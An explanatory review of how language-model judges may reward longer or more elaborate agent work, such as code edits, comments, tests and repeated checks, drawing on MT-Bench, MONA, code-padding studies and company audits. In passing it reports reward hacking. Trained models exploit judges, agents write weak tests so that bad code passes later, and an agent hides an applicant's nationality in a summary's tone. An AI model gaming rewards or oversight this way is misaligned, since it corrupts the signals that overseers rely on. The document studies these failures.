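# Length and thoroughness bias in language-model judges of code edits and tool calls

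## What does a judge rate when an agent acts, and when is a preference for more a bias?

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs or actions of another model. Developers use LLM judges where no program can check an answer and human raters would cost too much. Much of what these judges now rate is the work of agents, which are systems that carry out a task in steps and see the result of each step before taking the next. A step can be a file edit, a command or a call to an outside tool. To fix a bug, a coding agent may read six files, change forty lines, write three tests and run them twice. A judge rating this work has to decide whether changing forty lines was better than changing ten, and whether the second test run was careful or pointless.

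Length bias is a judge's tendency to score something higher for being longer or more elaborate even when it is no better. Researchers have studied it in written answers since 2023. It is harder to define for agents' actions, because an extra action has downsides that an extra sentence does not, and because a judge often has to rate the action before anyone knows its result.

### Scoring, comparing and rewarding

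The name "LLM-as-a-judge" comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They compared language models' verdicts with human preferences on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. GPT-4 agreed with humans more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. This somewhat overstates how well the judges do, because two raters will often agree by chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, corrected for chance across 21 judges and found that 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a moderate Cohen's kappa of about 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

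A judge can score a single answer, or it can compare two answers and pick the better one or call a tie. In either format, the developer may also give the judge a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues noted that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, while single scores may miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes. Researchers disagree about which format resists bias better. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, argued that context easily sways a single score and that comparison reduces the problem, but they ran most of their own bias tests only on pairs. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested both formats by adding features that judges like but that do not improve the answer. These features flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences, compared with 9% of absolute scores. On this evidence, single scoring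 is safer, at least against features of this kind.

Judges also supply rewards for training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts, receives a number for each, and shifts toward those that earned higher numbers. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method, samples several responses to the same query and learns from their rewards relative to one another, so even a judge that scores responses one at a time ends up ranking them. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives the example of eight responses, of which six receive 0.8, one 0.6 and one 0. In 15 of the 28 possible pairs, the rewards are identical and don't show which response was better. If a judge scores longer responses even slightly higher, length breaks such ties, and training favours the longer of two equally good responses. Other developers have the judge compare responses directly.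 *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) samples 16 completions for each prompt and has a judge compare neighbours around a ring, which takes 16 calls instead of the 120 needed to compare all pairs.

A judge's errors distort rankings when it is used for evaluation, but models can learn to exploit those errors when the judge supplies their training reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models trained against small judges with 1.7 billion parameters. All of the models eventually earned very high rewards from the judge that trained them, but a stronger judge's scores for them fell as training went on. The decline was most severe when the training judge gave its verdict without reasoning first.

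### Step approval

A developer training an agent can reward it once, for the finished result, or at every step. Step rewards can come from a process reward model, which is trained to score each intermediate step of a solution. Step approval is one kind of step reward, in which the reward is an overseer's estimate of how much the step helps, made before its results are known.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes myopic optimization to stop agents from learning multi-step plans that earn a high reward in ways the designer would reject, such as writing weak tests first so that bad code will pass them later. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent chooses its action to maximize the reward for the current step plus the expected sum of the rewards for all later steps. The later rewards give it a reason to set things up for the future, including in ways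 nobody wants. Myopic optimization instead trains each step only on its own reward.

An agent trained this way on the ordinary reward alone would see no point in reading a file or writing a test, because such steps pay off only later. MONA (the letters stand for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) puts the foresight back through the overseer. At state s_i the agent learns to choose the action a that maximizes

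r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a).

Here r^I is the instantaneous reward, meaning the reward or penalty the environment gives for the step itself. The approval, r^A, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In this scheme, a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from the environment that its next move could depend on, so an edit and the test run that follows it are separate steps.

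The approval must not depend on the observed consequences of the action. Farquhar and colleagues showed why with a loan task. An agent first summarized an application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then made a decision based on its summary. When they computed the approval by having a frozen model make the decision and scoring that decision, the agent learned to encode the nationality in the tone of the summary. They expect that in many cases the overseer should instead predict how useful the action will be, assuming the agent carries on afterwards, without observing what follows. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written formula, a learned reward model or an LLM judge.

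One MONA experiment used an LLM judge to score an agent that wrote tests for a small Python problem and then the code. The judge gave each test 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 otherwise. It averaged these scores, so a longer list of correct tests scored no higher than a short one. A separate reward term was highest for exactly ten tests, and the code reward fell by 0.002 per character, or between 0.2 and 1.0 for a typical answer. These controls removed the obvious ways to earn approval by writing more, so the results do not show how a judge without them would behave. MONA itself does not protect against a single step that looks better than it is, though it still worked with noisy approval in a toy gridworld.

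Under step approval, the judge's rating is thus a forecast. The judge sees the task, the history and the proposed action, but not the outcome. If the action adds a thirty-line test, the judge can see the test and its length but doesn't yet know whether it will ever catch anything.

### What researchers found for text

Zheng and colleagues ran an early test of the preference for length. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and placed the rephrased items in front of the originals. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded answer above the original in 91.3% of cases, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4.

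The preference for longer answers is partly reasonable, because longer answers tend to contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the quality that a judge perceives into desirability (correctness, consistency, absence of abuse), which does not depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. They had GPT-4 answer the 805 instructions of the AlpacaEval benchmark in different styles and then judge the results against its ordinary answers. Answers repeated three times lost to the originals, as did answers stuffed with broad, unrelated detail. Answers written to be detailed beat the originals, and the originals beat concise ones, so this judge did not simply reward word count. It could still err. When the model gave one long and one much shorter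 answer about whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose the long one and humans chose the short one.

Length is hard to separate from content. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) notes that rewriting an answer to make it longer may also change its fluency or style, while comparing naturally long and short answers doesn't show whether they were equally good. Ye and colleagues tested rewritten answers, using 500 pairs of answers to factual, mathematical and scientific questions. Lengthening an answer without adding information changed the verdict in roughly 2 to 12% of cases, depending on the judge, while asking again with the same answers changed it in at most 3%. One answer in each pair was clearly better to begin with, which makes a verdict hard to overturn. As padding increased, some judges favored the longer answer more and others favored it less.

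The split persists among newer models. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other and the correct verdict was a tie. Each model's score was the share of its verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was near neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the shorter answer at −0.12. When the shorter answer was truncated, all five models chose the complete answer in at least 88% of cases. The exact figures are best treated as approximate, because the set of pairs is small and comes from a single author.

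Norman and colleagues' results seem to contradict Soumik's. Across their 21 judges, including models from April 2026, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict stayed below 0.011 on MT-Bench, and it was close to zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3. One likely reason is that Soumik's paired answers differ only in length and wording, so a weak preference decides the verdict, while MT-Bench pairs come from different chatbots and often differ in quality, which outweighs a weak preference. Norman and colleagues warn that they used one set of instructions and one measure of length, and that the problem may return under others. Training on groups of responses resembles Soumik's case more than theirs, since a model's attempts at the same task will often be close in quality.

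### What changes when the judge rates actions

Ye and colleagues define a judge as biased if its verdict changes when a response is altered in a way that doesn't affect its correctness. This definition is wrong for actions, because one agent can act worse than another even when their results are equally correct. If two agents hand over identical code but one ran a pointless extra check, an unbiased judge should rate that agent lower because the check took time.

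The most obvious drawback of extra actions is the time they take, which is also the one a judge reading a transcript is least likely to notice, because a test suite that ran for ten minutes and one that ran for two seconds may each occupy one line. Edits also change a codebase that other people must read and maintain, and every later step of the agent starts from the changed version. However, actions are easier to examine than prose. No procedure for checking a paragraph of advice compares with deleting an added function and rerunning the tests, or replaying a task without the third search to see whether the result is worse.

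More information in an answer serves the reader, but the information from a tool call serves the agent, and its value depends on what the agent already knows. Reading a configuration file once is useful. Reading it again unchanged adds nothing unless the agent has lost the first copy from its context. A judge that sees only the current step cannot tell the first read from the second.

A preference for more can attach to several features of an agent's work:

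- More changed lines. A patch (the set of lines an edit adds, removes or changes) may be large because the fault was spread across the code, or because the agent rewrote a function that needed one new condition.
- More comments and other scaffolding, such as logging and error handling placed around the working logic. A comment that explains an odd constraint can save a colleague an hour, while one that restates the line beneath it is padding.
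- More tests. A new test is worth having if it would fail on some plausible mistake that the existing tests let through.
- More tool calls, including searches and file reads whose results the agent never uses.
- Repeated checks, where the agent verifies again what an earlier step has already settled.

A judge may have one of these preferences without the others. It may be rating a whole program on its own, an edit shown alongside the earlier code, or a single tool call in the middle of a run. A finding about padded programs is weak evidence about repeated test runs, because the judge sees different material and the extra work has different downsides.

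### A biased judge and a bloated agent

A judge's bias toward longer work is different from bloat in the agent's work, which is code or steps that someone could remove without making the result worse. Neither proves the other, but the bias may cause bloat. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how a model in training learns to produce longer responses because they reliably earn higher scores from the reward model, whether or not they are more helpful.

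A judge's strong preference for long patches does no harm to an agent that never trains on its scores. It also need not do harm if the designer has added a per-character penalty, as Farquhar and colleagues did, and the penalty outweighs the preference. Bloat can also appear without a judge. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) treats growing length as a general inefficiency of models trained by reinforcement learning. It addresses the problem both where the reward comes from human preferences and where it comes from a program that checks only the final answer, regardless of how long the working is.

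Long output is not always bloat either. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training runs in which the average response grew to about 4,900 tokens, from about 1,900 on legal questions and 2,400 on financial ones. Responses grew under every judge model. The paper leaves open whether the added text was useful elaboration or an attempt to please the judge. All the runs used the same reward format and length settings, which may have contributed as much to the growth as any judge did.

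Bias in a judge and bloat in an agent's work therefore need separate evidence. A researcher can test for bias by giving the judge pairs of actions whose relative worth is known and checking whether it favors the action that does more even when that action is no better. Testing for bloat means removing parts of the agent's work and checking whether the result gets worse. To show that the bias causes the bloat, the researcher also has to train otherwise identical agents under judges with and without the bias and compare their work.

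### Worth, measured in minutes

All this assumes a standard of worth that is independent of the judge. For a single step, a natural standard is how much later work the step is expected to save, given what is known just before it, minus the work the step itself takes. Whether a check was worth running therefore depends on what was known beforehand, not on whether it happened to find something. A judge shows length bias when it scores a larger action above a smaller alternative that is worth at least as much. That alternative may be to do nothing further.

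Suppose an agent has just finished an edit that has a 0.2 chance of containing a bug. An uncaught bug will take up 60 minutes later. The agent can run checks that take 2 minutes each. If there is a bug, each check has a 0.8 chance of catching it, and checks never raise false alarms. The checks are independent, so the next check still has a 0.8 chance of catching a bug that an earlier one missed. The time needed to repair a caught bug is small enough to ignore.

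The first check saves, on average, 0.2 × 0.8 × 60 = 9.6 minutes. After its cost of 2 minutes it is worth +7.6.

A check passes if there is no bug, which has probability 0.8, or if there is a bug and the check misses it, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a bug after one pass is 0.04 / (0.8 + 0.04), or about 0.048. A second check therefore saves 0.048 × 0.8 × 60, or about 2.3 minutes, and has a net value of +0.3. If it also passes, the chance of a bug falls to 0.008 / (0.8 + 0.008), or about 0.0099. A third check then saves less than half a minute and has a net value of −1.5. In terms of odds, which are easier to follow, the odds of a bug start at 1 to 4 and each pass divides them by five, giving 1 to 20 and then 1 to 100.

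Running the same test again on unchanged code is a different matter from running a new one. If the test always gives the same result on the same code, the agent knows the outcome in advance, the chance of a bug stays where it was, and the rerun is worth −2, its bare cost. (A test that sometimes passes and sometimes fails by accident is an exception, since a second run of it does carry some information.)

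| Step | Chance of a bug beforehand | Minutes saved, on average | Worth after the 2-minute cost | Score from a judge that ignores cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 20% | 9.6 | +7.6 | 9.6 |
| Second check, after one pass | 4.8% | 2.3 | +0.3 | 2.3 |
| Third check, after two passes | 1.0% | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Rerun of the first test, after it passed | 4.8% | 0 | −2 | 0 |

A judge that ignores the 2 minutes each check takes overrates every check by that amount. It still ranks the checks correctly, and it is right to score the first two above stopping. But it also scores the third above stopping, when the agent would do better to stop. It can make a mistake earlier, too, if the agent has another option. For example, a quick action worth 1 minute that takes almost no time is better than the second check, but this judge scores the check higher, by 2.3 to 1.

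In MONA's terms, the 9.6 minutes saved by the first check are the improvement in future prospects that r^A should estimate, and the 2 minutes it takes should be subtracted in r^I. If nothing in the reward penalises time, the sum of r^I and r^A will favour too many checks even if the overseer gets r^A exactly right.

Ignoring cost is the mildest error a judge could make. A judge that never updates on the earlier passes would value the third check as highly as the first, at +7.6, even if it counted the cost correctly. Ignoring cost also can't fully explain a positive score for the rerun, because the rerun saves nothing even before its cost is subtracted. A judge that gives one must be treating the rerun as new information or rewarding the appearance of diligence.

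Only a close comparison can expose the bias. Suppose an agent decides at the outset how many checks to run at most, and stops early if one finds the bug. A plan with no checks is worth 0 minutes, one check +7.6, two checks about +7.8 and three checks about +6.6. A judge that rates the three-check run above the run with none is correct by a wide margin. Preferring the three-check run to the two-check run is an error, but the difference in value is little more than a minute.

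Two is not always the right number of checks. With these figures, a further check is worthwhile as long as the chance of a remaining bug exceeds 1 in 24. If a missed bug took up 600 minutes instead of 60, as it might in software that handles payments, the third check would be worth about +2.8 and an agent that skipped it would be careless. Independence matters just as much. Tests written by the same agent from the same misreading of the task tend to miss the same bugs, and if the second check caught only 40% of what escaped the first, the second check would be worth −0.9.

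## Do judges score a whole program higher when it is padded?

Some judges change their verdict on a self-contained program when it contains an unused function. Nothing calls the function, so it cannot change the program's output, and a judge asked only whether the program is correct should give the same verdict with or without it. This makes an unused function a simpler case than a repeated check, whose worth depends on probabilities that researchers seldom know. There is strong evidence that one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, prefers padded programs, but GPT-4o became slightly stricter when it saw an unused function. No known study has repeated the experiment on judges released in 2026.

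### One unused function

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected 200 problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go) from beginners' contests on the programming site AtCoder. For each problem they took one correct and one wrong program, both written by people, and removed all comments. The wrong programs ran but gave wrong answers, so a judge could not reject them just for failing to compile.

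The judge received the task description and one program, with no tests or reference solution. It reasoned in writing, then answered "correct" or "incorrect". To pad a program, the researchers put an unused function at the top. They took these functions from correct solutions to other problems, so the padding looked like competent code. On average, it lengthened Python programs by about 64% and programs in the other languages by about a fifth.

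Adding one unused function moved accuracy by an average of 3.1 points up or down across all judges and languages, or about six programs in 200. Moon and colleagues saw no clear direction in these shifts. Looking at each judge separately shows more of a pattern. Since half of the programs are correct, the published accuracies give the share of programs that each judge called correct. Adding one unused function changed that share as follows.

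| Judge | Average change in programs judged correct (points) | Range across the five languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +3.0 | +1.9 to +4.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +1.0 | −2.0 to +5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.5 | −4.1 to +3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.1 | −2.0 to +1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.9 | −5.5 to +1.3 |
| GPT-4o | −2.7 | −5.6 to −0.3 |

Gemini gave favourable verdicts more often in all five languages, and GPT-4o gave them less often. The other judges gave them more often in some languages and less often in others. Moon and colleagues suggest that extra length pushes a judge toward "correct" while a stray function makes the code seem less coherent, so the two effects cancel. If so, the balance differs from judge to judge, and an average over all six hides this.

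In one of their examples, an unused function counted against a program. The task was to work out how long a group needs to travel through six cities when each vehicle has a limited capacity. The judge accepted a correct program but rejected it when an unused factorial function was added at the top. It claimed that the formula should have ended in "+ 4" instead of "− 1 + 5", although the two are equal. The judge never mentioned the added function in its reasoning, so its explanation would not have revealed what had changed the verdict.

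### Eight unused functions

Moon and colleagues then padded programs with up to eight unused functions, this time using only Python programs and only Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. Eight functions made the programs five to six times as long. Gemini's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 89.3% on correct programs and fell from 63.5% to 46.7% on wrong ones.

Padding led Gemini to answer "correct" more often, which raised its accuracy on correct programs and lowered it on wrong ones. Out of 200 programs of each kind, it accepted about 19 more of the correct ones and 34 more of the wrong ones, so its overall accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.0%.

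The next table gives Gemini's verdicts on the Python programs, including the results of changes other than unused functions.

| Change to the program | Correct programs judged correct | Wrong programs judged correct | All programs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 36.5% | 58.1% |
| 1 unused function | 81.6% | 43.2% | 62.4% |
| 2 unused functions | 82.8% | 39.7% | 61.3% |
| 4 unused functions | 85.0% | 50.3% | 67.6% |
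| 6 unused functions | 88.2% | 55.1% | 71.6% |
| 8 unused functions | 89.3% | 53.3% | 71.3% |
| Variables renamed to 24 random letters | 84.3% | 48.2% | 66.3% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 88.1% | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| Comment saying that a novice wrote the code | 76.0% | 32.2% | 54.1% |
| Two or three comments that misdescribe the code | 68.8% | 23.5% | 46.2% |

The effect of unused functions does not grow steadily with their number. Two had no more effect than one, and eight had no more than six. The programs with two unused functions were only about 5% longer than those with one, so the similar verdicts are consistent with judges responding to length rather than to the number of functions. However, a single comparison is weak evidence.

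The choice of judge is a more serious limit. Moon and colleagues picked Gemini because its accuracy was the most evenly balanced between correct and wrong programs. But Gemini also leaned furthest toward "correct" when one unused function was added. They did not try eight functions on GPT-4o, which had leaned toward "incorrect", so the result may not hold for judges in general.

### Is it the length that matters?

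An unused function makes a program longer and makes it look more complex. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not separate these two effects. The function may also have raised scores because it looked like the work of a good programmer. Adding an equally long block of plain filler, such as a licence notice, would help distinguish these explanations.

Renaming variables comes closer to changing length alone, because it adds no functions and leaves the logic unchanged. The researchers replaced every variable name with 24 random letters, and verdicts became more favourable in 80% of the cases they measured. They then varied the length of the names from 1 to 48 letters, again with Gemini and Python. One-letter names made verdicts less favourable than the original names did, but names of two or more letters made them more favourable, and the effect grew with length. A human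 reader would probably find the programs with long random names the hardest to follow.

Length cannot fully explain this result either. Two random letters are hardly longer than the names contestants use, such as "n" or "count", yet they already made Gemini more lenient. Random names also hide what each variable is for, which can make a mistake harder to find. One program calculated how many power strips someone needs and printed 0 in a case where the answer was 1. The judge identified the error in the original program, but when the variables were renamed, it wrote that the program "correctly outputs 0".

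Newer models can also misread code when its variables are renamed. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested models on CruxEval, a benchmark about what short programs compute. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99% to about 76% when the variables were renamed, while Gemini 3 Pro was less affected. The models were not judging programs in that test, but a judge that cannot work out what a program does has little basis for rejecting it.

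Comments had large effects for their size. The words "correct code" at the top of a program raised Gemini's share of favourable verdicts by 10 points, while eight unused functions raised it by 13. The same comment had a larger effect on Llama 3.1 70B, raising the share of correct Python programs it accepted from 49% to 83%. Comments that misdescribed the code also made programs longer, but they lowered Gemini's share by 12 points. The content of an addition can therefore matter more than its length, so a test of length bias needs padding that makes no claim about the program.

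### Writing test cases first

Moon and colleagues tried to make the judge more careful by having it write test cases before it saw the program. Gemini read the task description and wrote at least three inputs with their expected outputs. It then received the program and reasoned through these tests without running the code.

This method did not reduce the effect of padding. Adding one unused function raised the share of programs judged correct by 4.6 points, compared with 4.3 points under the ordinary instructions. But it reduced the effect of misleading comments from about 12 points to about 3. It also lowered Gemini's average accuracy on the original programs from 71.6% to 66.8%.

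The judge was still predicting how the program would behave, and the padding could influence that prediction. Running the tests would avoid this problem, because an unused function doesn't change a program's output.

### Telling the judge that an answer is long

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, changed the prompt but not the code. Their preprint uses 5,352 pairs of answers from *CodeJudgeBench*, a benchmark by Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026). Each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer. The answers are new programs in 2,103 pairs, repairs of faulty programs in 2,409, and unit tests in 840. Each unit test gives an input and its expected output. The judge writes its own answer first, then must choose between the two in the pair, with no ties allowed.

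The verbosity cue was a note in the prompt that described the first answer as "an extended, highly detailed response" and the second as concise and to the point. Elsewhere the paper describes the cue as a long note in which the first answer justifies itself, but the prompt it prints contains only these short descriptions. The note was the same for every pair of answers, so the answer labelled detailed could be the shorter one. Zhao and colleagues ran the two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Qwen3-4B, with the correct answer first and again with it second.

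Both models chose an answer less often when it was labelled detailed. When the correct program came first, and so carried the label, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's accuracy fell from 61% without the label to 30% with it. When it came second, accuracy rose from 44% to 72%.

| Judge | Task | First answer chosen, no cue | First answer chosen when labelled detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | New programs | 58% | 29% |
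| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Repairs | 59% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Unit tests | 62% | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | New programs | 46% | 39% |
| Qwen3-4B | Repairs | 47% | 44% |
| Qwen3-4B | Unit tests | 44% | 31% |

This does not contradict the result for Gemini, which was given longer code with no label. In the Qwen experiment, the code stayed the same and only the label changed. The cue also described both answers at once, so the models may have been rewarding the compliment "to the point" rather than penalising detail. The wording clearly matters, because a different note raised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's preference for the first answer from 58% to 71% on new programs. That note described the first answer as having detailed step-by-step reasoning and the second as having only a conclusion.

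Neither model was a dependable judge to begin with. Without any cue, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave the same verdict twice on only 59% of new-program pairs and 50% of unit-test pairs, about what chance would produce. Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict on only 44% of items. On many of the others, it wrote until it hit its output limit or began to solve the programming task itself.

The paper also reports results for a GPT model of unspecified version, tested only with the correct answer placed first. With the verbosity cue, its accuracy fell by 9.94 points on new programs, 5.25 on repairs and 15.74 on unit tests. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by the same amounts when the correct answer came first, and the two models' changes also match to two decimal places at every level of difficulty. Two different models would be very unlikely to produce such a match, so the GPT figures should not count as independent evidence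 unless Zhao and colleagues can explain the match.

The remaining evidence, from two small models, suggests that a judge can favor an answer less when a label describes it as long. This evidence concerns descriptions of code and does not show how either model would judge a padded program.

### Newer judges

The six judges in the first table date from 2024 and early 2025. The published version of the study adds two older CodeLlama models. No known study has repeated the padding experiment on judges released in 2026.

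Jiang and colleagues came closest to a replication. They tested 26 judges, including models trained to reason at length before answering. All were unstable, and their verdicts changed with the order of the answers, the names of variables and misleading comments. Some small reasoning models did better than much larger models without such training, but they were still unstable. Moon and colleagues had already found that renaming variables and adding misleading comments affected older judges. Jiang and colleagues' results make it less likely that newer judges ignore surface features altogether, but they do not show whether those judges prefer padded code.

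Results for written answers are not a reliable guide to how judges score padded programs either. Soumik's judges differed even in the direction of their preference, so researchers may have to measure that preference separately for each judge.

The study would be easy to repeat, because the programs come from a public collection and no model needs training. A repeat would be more useful if it tested every judge with eight added functions, included plain filler of the same length, and asked some judges to choose between the padded and unpadded versions of the same program. Moon and colleagues did not test that choice, because they always showed the judge one program at a time.

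Even a clear result would apply mainly to short contest programs with padding that never runs. Judging is harder in experiments that add scaffolding to patches, because the added logging and error handling do run and are sometimes useful.

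## Do judges score an edit higher when it changes more lines or adds comments and tests?

The few controlled experiments on edits suggest that judges do not reward added comments, logging or error handling. One company's judge gave patches nearly the same scores after comments were added, and lower scores after logging and error handling were added. But that judge used a checklist that partly rewarded staying within the task, so a judge asked for an overall grade may behave differently. No known study has varied only the number of changed lines or only the number of added tests.

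Size matters more for an edit than for a contest program because an edit is meant to make a particular change. *Reducing AI-Generated CodeSlop via Agent Trajectory Minimization* describes how surplus changes get into a patch when an agent abandons an idea but leaves part of it in the final version. Each leftover may seem harmless, but they accumulate as agents take over more of a codebase and make the code harder to maintain. A judge that marks down an unrequested change can therefore be right even if every test passes.

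### Padding patches that had failed

The experiments appear in *The effort halo*, a 2026 audit that Faros published on its own website without peer review. Faros sells a service that reruns a customer's past engineering tasks with different models and has an LLM judge score the resulting patches. Faros therefore has a commercial interest in the judge's reputation, although it reported a fault in the judge.

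The judge scores each patch against a rubric. In the general method described in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), a rubric splits correctness into a few explicit, weighted criteria, and a rule combines the judge's scores on them into one. At Faros, one model explores the repository and writes a rubric for the task. A second model then scores the patch without running the code or knowing which model wrote it. According to Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions*, this judge answers yes or no for each criterion, and the score is the weighted share of criteria that the patch meets.

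Faros first compared the judge's scores for patches that had failed their tests, using seven models and 217 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark. The models' average scores for these patches ranged from 0.68 to 0.87 out of 1. Some of this spread is legitimate, because a strong model's failures tend to be closer to working. But the models' averages still differed among patches that passed none of their tests. In that group, a model that had solved 16% of the tasks averaged 0.86, higher than a model that had solved 33%. Faros calls this the effort halo, meaning extra credit for failed code that looks like the work of a thorough engineer.

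Faros first suspected that comments were raising scores, because models that scored higher than their results justified also wrote more comments. Logging and error handling correlated even more strongly with over-scoring. Faros then added these features to failed patches without changing the faulty logic, and had the judge score the patches again.

| Feature of the patch | Correlation with over-scoring across models | Change in score when Faros added the feature |
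|---|---|---|
| Logging or print statements | +0.71 | −0.03 to −0.07, together with error handling and a few comments |
| Error handling | +0.54 | Same experiment as logging |
| Comment lines | +0.50 | −0.009 |
| Files touched | +0.36 | No experiment reported |
| Helper functions | +0.32 | No experiment reported |

The figure for comments comes from adding neutral comments, some of which repeated the task's wording. Adding comments that claimed the patch was correct and complete changed the score by +0.003, and removing the model's own comments changed it by −0.006. None of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

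Moon and colleagues found that a similar comment, "correct code", had a large effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Faros's rubric may explain the difference, because a comment claiming that a patch is complete doesn't help a judge decide whether, say, a function rejects an empty list. The difference could also come from the judge models, since the two teams may have used different ones.

For the scaffolding experiment, Faros had a frontier model add about nine logging lines, four error-handling wrappers and five comments to each of 149 failed Python patches. A mechanical check confirmed that the faulty logic was unchanged. The average score fell by 0.05 for Python patches, 0.07 for TypeScript and JavaScript patches, and 0.03 for Go patches. Larger additions lowered scores more, and no failed patch gained enough to look like a solved task.

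These changes are small. Faros treats a gap of less than 0.07 between two models' averages as a tie. The scaffolding experiment can detect smaller differences because it compares two scores of the same patch, and a control group of unchanged patches received almost the same scores when judged again.

### The rubric items on scope

Scores fell most on rubric items about whether the patch stayed within its intended scope. Such items could produce a fall of this size. Suppose a scope item carries a tenth of the total weight. If the scaffolding changes the judge's answer on that item from yes to no for half of the patches and affects nothing else, the average score falls by 0.05.

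Scaffolding has few ways to raise a score under this kind of rubric. A criterion is unlikely to require a log line unless the task required one, so the added lines usually add no points, and they can lower the score if the rubric has an item on scope. The experiment therefore tests the rubric and the judge together. It doesn't show how the same model would rate scaffolding if a developer asked it how good the patch was, without a rubric.

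The lower scores are the opposite of length bias, and they may be correct. Log lines around broken code don't fix it, and a reviewer still has to read them. Faros did not measure what the additions were worth to a maintainer, so its results don't show whether a loss of 0.05 is the right penalty.

Faros padded only patches that had failed. In a patch that works, a new error handler might prevent a crash, or it might hide a fault that it should report to the caller. Nobody has reported whether this judge would lower the patch's score in either case.

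### Why the correlations pointed the other way

The correlations come from comparing different models. A model that writes more log lines than the others also differs in how it splits up functions, names variables and fits new code into old. If the judge gives higher scores for any of those differences, its scores will correlate with logging even if logging itself has no effect. The experiments avoid this problem by comparing two versions of the same patch that differ only in the added log lines.

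Logging was also too rare to explain the halo. It appeared in about 3% of the failed patches, and error handling appeared in about 10%. Even if the judge had added 0.3 to the score of every patch with logging, the overall average would have risen by less than 0.01, compared with a gap of 0.19 between the highest- and lowest-scoring models.

Some of the correlations may be due to chance. If they were calculated from the seven models in the first test, as seems likely, a correlation would have to reach about 0.75 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only the one for logging comes close.

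The inserted scaffolding may also have looked out of place, because Faros had another model add log lines to finished code. A model that plans to log an operation may write the surrounding code differently. The experiment shows that an agent could not have raised its score by adding scaffolding at the end, but it does not rule out a preference for code written with logging in mind from the start.

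Faros concluded that the judge responds to the overall structure of a patch, but it reached this explanation by ruling out others and did not test it directly. Its best supporting evidence is a comparison of patches from the same model run with different harnesses, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and runs it as an agent. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of smaller bug fixes, failed patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.68 with a harness called Agentless and 0.47 with one called SWE-agent. For GPT-4o, the averages were 0.61 and 0.40.

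Faros attributes the 0.21 gap to style because the model's ability did not change. But a harness can also affect which tasks a model fails and how close its failures come to working. The patches in the two groups may therefore have differed in quality, and the effects of quality and style cannot be separated using the averages alone.

A failed test also doesn't prove that a patch is bad. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied patches that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests but mostly failed a stricter set. For 32 of the 55 patches they classed as wrong, the original request may not have required what the failing test checked. If Faros's benchmarks contain similar cases, some high scores for failed patches were deserved, which would weaken the evidence for the halo. The padding experiments are less affected because both versions of a patch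 have the same faults.

The halo mainly affects comparisons between models. According to Faros, a model's style raises or lowers the scores of its good and bad patches alike, so the halo matters much less when a judge chooses among several patches for one task.

### A judge that preferred small patches

*All that glitters* (Avraham) describes an experiment at AI21 Labs, a language-model developer, in which a judge showed the opposite of length bias. The judge, part of the company's Maestro framework, evaluated coding agents' work on SWE-bench. It strongly preferred minimal, clean and focused patches that resembled the benchmark's reference ("gold") solutions, and chose them over less polished patches that worked.

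The researchers first suspected that the judge's model had seen the gold answers during training. But the preference persisted on a newer dataset whose answers the model had not seen, so memorization could not fully explain it. They then reduced the bias by writing more detailed instructions that put correctness and completeness ahead of minimality and style.

Rating a small patch that fails above a larger one that works is a serious error. But the small patches that the judge scored higher were also tidy and focused, so the experiment does not show that size affected the scores. Like Faros's audit, this is a company's account of its own judge.

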